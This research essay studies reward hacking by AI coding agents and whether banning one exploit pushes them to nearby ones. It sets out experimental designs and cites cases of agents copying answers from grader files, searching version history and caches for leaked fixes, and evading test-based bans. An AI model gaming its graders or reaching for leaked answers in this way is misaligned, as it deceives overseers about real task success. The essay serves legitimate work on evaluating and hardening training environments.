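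Thaman tested 13 models in the original environment and in a hardened one, which randomized intermediate results, verified each step, protected the files used for grading and limited which files the agent could read. Exploits fell from 6.5 percent of runs in the original environment to 0.8 percent in the hardened one. Task success was 83.2 percent in the original and 82.8 percent in the hardened version, a difference that chance could easily produce.

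In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead used two calls to list the directory and copy the identifiers from a file meant for the grader. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, the same agent solved the task honestly, with a solution well inside the boundary of allowed behavior.

The hardened environment had only 12 percent as many detected exploits as before. Even if all of them were replacements for blocked exploits, blocking an exploit did not usually lead to a neighboring one that the detection rules could recognize. A new kind of exploit might escape those rules, however. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent, which is as high as the original exploit rate. Checking unflagged runs from the hardened environment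 alone would be a better test, since new exploits should appear there.

The steady success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Copying leaked answers made up 24 percent of exploits, or about 1.6 percent of runs in the original environment. Even if all those runs had failed once the answers were removed, the success rate would have fallen by only about 1.6 percentage points. Other exploits, such as inventing plausible results, should fail the hidden check anyway, so blocking them would not lower the success rate.

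In another case, a barrier turned many successes into failures. Gui cites a report by Cursor, a maker of coding software, on a leading model that had retrieved existing fixes in most of the tasks it solved. Its score fell substantially when it lost access to the version history and the web, so it did not make up the loss through honest work or other exploits.

One likely reason the results differ is how hard the honest solution is. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average went from 4.6 to 9.2 percent. A barrier that leads models to work honestly on a manageable task might therefore lead them to search for other exploits on a harder one, so an experiment should include both.

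### Answers left in the repository

Developers often train and test coding agents on real software projects. They restore a project to an earlier date, ask the agent to fix a bug that human programmers have since fixed, and run hidden tests on the result. If the project's later history or copies of the finished code remain on the machine, the agent can copy the fix. Gui notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, has reported related behavior, including models that copied the grader's answers.

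Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly training rewarded such copying. In an early run, their model exploited exposed solutions in 12.33 percent of all its attempts at one group of tasks, but in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Attempts that copied a solution were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't.

The researchers illustrate this with an agent that retrieved a fix from version history, one that copied code from a build directory and one that found it in a parallel source directory. The three examples come from different groups of tasks, and each agent used a route that was open at the time. The variety may only reflect where the answer happened to be available in each environment, rather than agents switching routes as developers closed them. Zhang and colleagues later removed all of these sources. To show displacement, they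 would have needed to close only one and record whether agents then used the others more often.

Gui's own experiment began with the routes to the answer already closed. He gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three runs per task. The models could read files but not change them, they had no network access, and the version history contained nothing from after the starting date. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Two MiniMax models did so on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only one of the ten, a task where searching installed packages was a normal part of the work. Apart from the two MiniMax models, none searched when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a file type label, which is more evidence that difficulty matters.

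Gui groups the searches into three levels of severity: looking for later versions through ordinary version control, examining the version control system's raw storage, and searching the rest of the machine. He describes models as escalating through these levels when their attempts fail, but the two runs he reproduces in detail don't follow that order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started with the rest of the machine, then searched the project's history and raw storage, tried the network, and finally searched the package caches. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it before looking for later versions in the project. Both models eventually stopped searching and worked without the answer.

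These records show models trying one route after another as each fails, a sequence that a list of exploits can't show. They don't show that closing a route caused the next attempt, because every route was closed from the start and Gui never tested the models with any of them open. A model that checks five places out of habit would leave much the same record. Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The reward figures from Zhang and colleagues make that plausible, but Gui didn't train the models or test them before and after such training.

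A more informative experiment would start with both the version history and a cached copy available, and record which ones each model opens, in what order, and whether it uses what it finds. The experimenter would then block access to only the history and run the same tasks again. As a control, other runs would block a directory that the models never use. Some runs would also provide a cache with no answer in it. If the models start opening the cache only after the history is blocked, they are searching for a substitute. If they keep using it only when it contains the answer, they are doing so because it raises their score.

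## Telling a moved solution from a leaking prohibition

An agent that opens a cached answer only after someone blocks the version history has changed its behavior. If it was already opening the cache before the block, the block may only have increased the share of its solutions that use the cache.

### The truncation baseline

Suppose that before a ban, a solver uses one exploit in 60 percent of its attempts, a close variant of it in 5 percent, an honest solution in 25 percent and a distant exploit in 10 percent. The designers then ban the first exploit. The truncation baseline deletes the banned solutions and scales up the rest in proportion, so a solution with share p before the ban should afterward have a share of

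p / (1 − b),

where b is the banned share. Here 1 − b is 0.4, so every surviving share grows 2.5 times.

| Solution | Before the ban | Truncation baseline | Observed after the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned exploit | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Close variant | 5% | 12.5% | 55% | +42.5 |
| Honest solution | 25% | 62.5% | 35% | −27.5 |
| Distant exploit | 10% | 25% | 10% | −15 |

The close variant gained 50 points. Deletion alone accounts for 7.5 of them, and the other 42.5 are displacement.

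The calculation can be badly wrong if it pools tasks that the solver treats differently. Suppose 65 of every 100 attempts are at hard tasks, where the solver uses the banned exploit 60 times and the close variant 5 times. The other 35 are at easy tasks, where it uses the honest solution 25 times and the distant exploit 10 times. The pooled shares are the same as before. But on the hard tasks, deleting the banned exploit leaves only the close variant, so the correct baseline for the variant is 65 percent of all attempts, rather than the 12.5 percent that pooling gives. An observed share of 55 percent would be below that baseline. The experimenter should calculate the baseline for each task and average the results.

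This takes many samples, because the baseline depends on the attempts left after deletion. In the example, 200 attempts before the ban leave 80 after deletion, and 10 of those use the close variant. The 95 percent interval for the variant's baseline is about 6 to 22 percent, and it would be far wider for a single task with 10 attempts.

The experimenter needs to make another adjustment if the solver compares candidates and keeps the best. Suppose both remaining exploits score equally well and beat the honest solution, and the solver picks the best of ten allowed candidates. Even if it proposes them in the same relative proportions as before the ban, it will choose the close variant 33 percent of the time, the distant exploit 66 percent and the honest solution 1 percent. The experimenter can allow for this by saving all the candidates from before the ban, deleting the forbidden ones and rerunning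 the selection. Only a difference between that result and the solver's choices after the ban shows that the solver has begun to propose different candidates.

### Replaying old solutions

The baseline estimates a leak from shares, but an experimenter can also measure it directly by saving solutions from before the ban and running each one under the new rule. Suppose the designers in the example meant to forbid the close variant as well. Of 100 saved solutions, 65 are ones they wanted to forbid, and the rule blocks 60 of those. The leak is the remaining 5, or about 8 percent of the unwanted solutions. Running the 25 honest solutions under the rule shows whether it also blocks legitimate work.

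Running the solutions is a more reliable check on a prohibition than a judge's opinion. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model wrote tests meant to block known exploits in software tasks, and a judge model decided whether each test would work. Running the code could check 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and only 31 of those were right. In 16 cases the exploit still passed, and in the other 14 the test rejected the correct solution. In one set of repairs, the judge counted seven of eight tasks as fixed, while execution confirmed one. Someone who trusted the judge and then saw exploits continue could easily have mistaken the old exploits for new ones.

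The saved solutions also have to be the verified ones. In the same project, a later run overwrote the file of saved exploits, and no error revealed the change. A second set of repairs therefore targeted 20 texts, 19 of which differed from the exploits that the author had verified.

The archive's contents depend on which model searched for exploits. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4 percent of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, found them in 57.8 percent. An exploit that appears after a ban may therefore be missing from the archive only because a weaker model built the archive.

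Replaying old exploits can show that they no longer work, but not that no others exist. *P2Patch* (2026), which describes an automated system for repairing software vulnerabilities, tests the two separately. After a repair passes its checks, an attacking program tries to trigger the same flaw in a different way. If it fails, the system's designers conclude only that it found nothing within the limits set for its search.

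### One model, two test suites

The closest published experiment to the one needed here holds the solver fixed and varies what the rule covers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks under two reward schemes. One rewarded programs that passed the tasks' original tests, about three per task. The other used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both schemes used the same starting model, tasks, random seeds and number of training steps (400), and Zhang ran each five times.

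Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This is a truncation baseline because it measures errors only among the programs left after removing those the original tests reject. Tasks with a large leak before training also tended to have a large leak during it, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Under the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose from 14.5 percent early in training to 15.2 percent late, a change that chance could explain.

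Zhang also looked at 11 tasks where the same kind of error persisted. On nine of them, the untrained model's accepted errors had the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained model's did. The tests had accepted mistakes the model was already making, and training didn't noticeably add to them. Results were similar for two other small models, with the share of accepted errors staying flat in one and falling in the other.

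Three tasks, one for each model, look like exceptions, but their small baseline samples could explain the apparent displacement. The check before training found no leak on these tasks, yet more than half of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests during training. At most four of the 16 early programs for each task had passed the original tests, and finding no errors among four programs is compatible with a true error rate of 60 percent.

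Other training runs do show growth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked only at grading criteria that a model was newly credited with meeting, and had a separate panel of judges check whether the model really met them. On medical questions with a weak grader, the panel rejected about 39 percent of the new credits at first, and about 25 percentage points more by the end of training. Models of three sizes showed the same pattern. This measure usefully leaves out errors present from the start, but it doesn't show whether the new errors resembled anything forbidden.

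Zhang's design would need two changes to test the alignment prediction. The first is to add a rule partway through training. The original training had no such change, so the model had no old exploit to stay close to. The second is to make the extra tests a stricter version of the originals. On 313 of the 378 tasks in the full collection, the two sets had no test in common, so a program could pass the extra tests and fail the original ones. In an experiment on prohibitions, the complete ban should forbid everything the partial ban forbids, plus the routes the partial ban leaves open.

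### What retraining adds

A frozen solver keeps the same parameters after a ban, while a retrained one continues learning under the new rule. Running only the frozen solver would miss any movement that requires learning. Liu and colleagues found large differences between the two when both faced a growing list of rules. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robots' behavior, describes a related problem in which statistical guarantees for a failure detector can hold for a frozen robot policy but weaken once the policy trains against the detector.

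Running only the retrained solver is risky too, because training can make a common solution more common even if its reward is no higher than that of the alternatives. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work this out for a simple model that chooses among a correct answer, an exploit and a rejected answer. The grader gives the correct answer and the exploit the same reward. Let p_G and p_H be the probabilities of the correct answer and the exploit, and p their sum. Under idealized training, the logarithm of the ratio p_H/p_G changes at the rate

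(1 − p)(p_H − p_G).

The ratio keeps rising until every answer earns the reward if the exploit is more common than the correct answer, and falls if the correct answer is more common. Moya and colleagues don't claim that every neural network behaves like this.

The same rule applies to the worked example if all three surviving solutions earn the same reward. The honest solution starts out as the most common of the three, so this process would lower the close variant's share and can't explain a rise to 55 percent. But if the shares had been reversed, with the close variant at 25 percent and the honest solution at 5, the close variant would have reached about 80 percent by the time training had reduced the banned exploit to about 5 percent. That share is well above the close variant's truncation baseline of 62.5 percent, even though nothing in the process favors solutions similar to the exploit.

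Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. The model had first learned from examples with equal numbers of copied hints and correct answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of its answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. So training can strongly favor one of two solutions even when they start from similar positions and earn the same reward. In this case, that may be because copying is easier to learn.

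### Near and far exploits with equal scores

A solver may also settle on a close variant of the banned exploit just because it scores well. An experimenter can test whether closeness itself matters by planting two exploits that the ban doesn't cover and that earn the same score. The near exploit uses almost the same mechanism as the banned one, and the far exploit uses a different mechanism. The exploit we should expect the solver to choose depends on how it searches.

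| Kind of search | Both exploits score the same | The far exploit scores slightly more |
|---|---|---|
| Local search, which makes small changes to its last solution and keeps improvements | Near exploit | Near exploit, unless a series of small improvements leads to the far one |
| Full maximizer, which compares every allowed solution | Either one, depending on how it breaks ties | Far exploit |
| Random exploration, which ignores the score | Each as often as the search happens on it | No change |

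The experimenter can then raise the far exploit's score until the solver chooses each exploit half the time. The number of extra points needed measures how strongly distance counts against an exploit in the solver's choice. This number is zero for a full maximizer, while a local searcher might pass up a large improvement.

A full maximizer selects an exploit similar to the banned solution only if that exploit scores higher than every other allowed solution. Without training anything, a researcher can check whether similar solutions earn similar scores by scoring allowed solutions at various distances from the banned one.

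Equal scores aren't enough for a fair comparison, because one exploit may be much easier to find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI grader one artificial bias at a time, such as favoring certain words or self-praise. Every bias carried the same bonus. On medical questions, the model began exploiting a bias toward blessing phrases at step 68, but a bias toward self-praise only at step 460. In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model never began exploiting the bias.

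The model's ability to produce a feature on request didn't explain the delay. It praised itself in 95 percent of trials when asked, yet self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both sets of tasks. The delay was better predicted by whether the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, since rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature, but this comparison rests on only six runs. Ability seemed to matter more for how fast an exploit spread. The model produced a required format in only 66 percent of trials, and its use of that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

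Small differences in access can have large effects. When Roth and colleagues told models where to find a file containing the answer, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run. Neither model ever read it when the file was in the starting directory and they had to list the contents to find it.

To check that two exploits are equally easy to find, an experimenter can plant each one alone, with no earlier ban, and compare how long fresh solvers take to find it. The experimenter can then cancel any remaining difference by reversing the roles. Suppose exploit P resembles banned exploit A, and exploit Q resembles banned exploit B. Half the solvers learn A and then face a ban on A, and the other half do the same with B. If 70 percent choose P over Q after the ban on A and 40 percent do so after the ban on B, the average is 55 percent, so P is slightly easier to find or more attractive. Closeness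 to the old exploit adds 15 points in one group and subtracts 15 in the other.

### A crossed experiment

One experiment on software agents can combine these pieces by varying three factors, each with two values, for eight combinations in total. The first factor is search strength, measured as the number of tool calls the agent may make per task, say 10 or 100. The second is whether the ban is partial or complete, and the third is whether the solver is frozen or retrained after the ban.

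The tasks contain some exploits that the agent already uses, plus two hidden ones, one near and one far, that earn the same score and are equally hard to find. An agent with 10 tool calls almost never finds the hidden pair. The partial ban blocks only the exploits already in use, and the complete ban blocks the hidden pair as well. Both bans are enforced technically, so the agent learns about them only when a route fails. Other runs could add a written rule to measure the effect of reading it.

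Suppose that before the ban, the agent with 100 tool calls uses the familiar exploits in 60 percent of attempts, the honest solution in 36 percent, and each hidden exploit in 2 percent. The truncation baseline for each hidden exploit under the partial ban is then 5 percent.

| Ban | Search | Solver | If the ban only leaks | If exploration is random | If the nearest unblocked strategy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
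| Partial | Weak | Frozen | Almost no exploits | Almost no exploits | Almost no exploits |
| Partial | Weak | Retrained | Almost no exploits | Almost no exploits | Almost no exploits, the calm after the ban |
| Partial | Strong | Frozen | Near 5%, far 5% | Near and far equally common, perhaps above 5% because blocked agents wander more | Near above 5% if the agent looks for a substitute within an attempt, otherwise 5% |
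| Partial | Strong | Retrained | Both about 5%, or both higher by the same amount if training amplifies them | Both as common as when the rewards are shuffled | Near far above 5%, and above the far exploit |
| Complete | Weak or strong | Frozen or retrained | No exploits | No exploits | No exploits, though honest solutions may lie close to the boundary |

Most of the table can't distinguish the explanations. They all predict few exploits with weak search, so testing only weak agents wouldn't show which is right. The interaction between search strength and the ban's coverage is more informative. Suppose that among retrained agents under the partial ban, exploits of any kind rise from 2 percent of attempts with weak search to 45 percent with strong search, and that under the complete ban they rise from 1 to 4 percent. The interaction is (45 − 2) − (4 − 1), or 40 percentage points. The near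 exploit also has to account for most of the rise, because if near and far exploits rise equally, the agent is seeking score without regard to distance, as a full maximizer would.

If the 4 percent under the complete ban consists of exploits that no one planted, the ban wasn't actually complete, and the domain had more exploits than its designers realized.

Arbital's story is about a single AI whose range of plans widens over time, so some agents should go through both stages. The experimenter would retrain them under the partial ban with 10 tool calls, wait until exploits have stayed rare for a set number of steps, and then allow 100 calls without changing the ban. Agents that never faced a ban should get the same increase at the same point, because exploits can become common after a quiet period even without a ban. A model that can tamper with its grader may fail at first, give up for a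 while, and later succeed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on faulty graders, calls this pattern a rebound and finds that it happens most readily when honest work earns little reward.

Zhong and colleagues built repairs against a weaker attacker that could read the grader's code, then tested them against a stronger attacker that couldn't. This is a sensible test of a practical defense, but the attackers differed in both strength and access to the code, so the result can't show the effect of strength alone.

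### Runs, labels and criteria

An interaction takes many more runs to detect than a simple difference. Suppose the exploit rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. Detecting a 20-point difference between two groups, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, takes about 9 runs per group, or 18 in all. Detecting a 20-point interaction takes about 18 runs in each of four groups, or 72 in all. Matching the groups by starting model and random seed can reduce these numbers if matched runs behave alike. With only five matched pairs, as in Zhang's experiment, the smallest possible p-value in an exact one-sided test is 0.031.

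Software can flag the planted exploits, but someone has to classify the unplanned ones. Whoever does this shouldn't know which ban was in force, how strong the search was, or whether a solution came from before or after the ban. Otherwise they may see a resemblance to the banned exploit because they expect one. They also need a category for cases they can't explain. Zeng and colleagues, for example, let their judge label an attack as an exploit, legitimate work or an unexplained reward.

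The classifiers should also check that each supposed exploit is real. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, an attacker that hadn't seen the correct fix produced 91 passing "exploits", but 28 of them turned out to be the correct fix. Adding a second reviewer can also change the results considerably. In a sample of 873 programs that had earned a reward, one AI reviewer found 60 wrong fixes. Another, which didn't see the first one's labels, agreed on 56 of those and added 32 more. The error rate was therefore 6.4 percent if both reviewers had to agree and 10.5 percent if one was enough.

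Researchers should settle the main comparison, the distance measure, the smallest effect that matters and the rules for classifying exploits before they collect data, and publish these choices with a date. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reserves the term "pre-registered" for seven dated plans. It describes one other result only as predicted, because that prediction was written down before the experiment but not timestamped.

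Zhang's experience shows how such a plan can catch problems with error labels. A trial of the labels failed because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on flaws in the tests. A replacement trial also failed when evidence overturned 6 of 20 cases. Zhang reported both failures, checked all 2,821 accepted errors from the main model, and required any later trial to have at least an 80 percent chance of passing if the labels were sound. As the classification rules improved, the share of accepted errors that were wrong programs fell from 69 to 48 percent. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests.

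The plan is also a reason to give less weight to findings it didn't include. Zhang noticed afterward that on unseen tasks with leaky tests, models trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower. But there were 106 reasonable ways to run that analysis, and adjusting for them raised the p-value to between 0.09 and 0.39.

### Null results and stronger systems

Someone who accepts Arbital's argument could object that a null result on present systems means little, because in the heroin story the worst plan appears only after a long period when all seems well. Arbital gives this as a reason to worry about short-term incentives, since developers who remove every visible problem from today's system may still find it unsafe once it becomes more capable.

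A solver's strength depends on the problem. If a problem has only a million possible solutions, an ordinary computer can score all of them, and no future system could beat the best one it finds. A researcher could ban the best solution and others of its kind, find the best one left, and repeat this across thousands of such problems. The rule writers would see only a small sample of the solutions, so that the domain stays rich from their point of view. If the best remaining solution were usually far from the banned one, that would be evidence against the idea that maximizers settle on near neighbors, at least in problems of this type. The experiment would not show whether real tasks resemble these problems.

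A null result from trained models would also make it hard to maintain that boundary-seeking explains the repeated exploits by similar models on similar tasks. The result would be null if agents can carry out the near exploit whenever someone asks, but its share stays within 3 points of the baseline as the budget rises from 10 to 1,000 tool calls. Anyone who still expected boundary-seeking at 100,000 calls would need to say what changes in between. Zhang's null result is also limited to the conditions tested. In models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over 400 steps, the leaky tests reduced performance on unseen tasks by less than 0.75 points on average, and Zhang claims nothing beyond that.

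Such a result would not make it safe to rely on a list of bans for a much stronger system. Exploits can appear suddenly, as they did in Gallego's evolutionary runs, so a flat curve may later jump. A more capable model might also recognize the experiment and behave differently in it. Developers would have to repeat the test as their systems improved.

The prediction becomes untestable if its supporters can explain away every null result. They could say afterward that the solver was too weak, that the domain wasn't rich enough, that the solver wasn't choosing by consequences, or that it had learned exactly what the designers wanted. To prevent this, the experimenter has to show beforehand that the preconditions hold, for instance by confirming that unblocked neighbors exist, that they score well, and that the solver can find them.

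The meaning of "nearest" can be just as flexible. Altering people's brains to release opiates has a similar effect to giving them heroin, but the method is hardly similar at all. If researchers choose the measure of similarity after seeing the new exploit, they can make almost any exploit count as near. Supporters who expect the effect only in far stronger systems can still make a testable claim by predicting a trend, such as the frequency of a near exploit rising further above its baseline with every tenfold increase in search.
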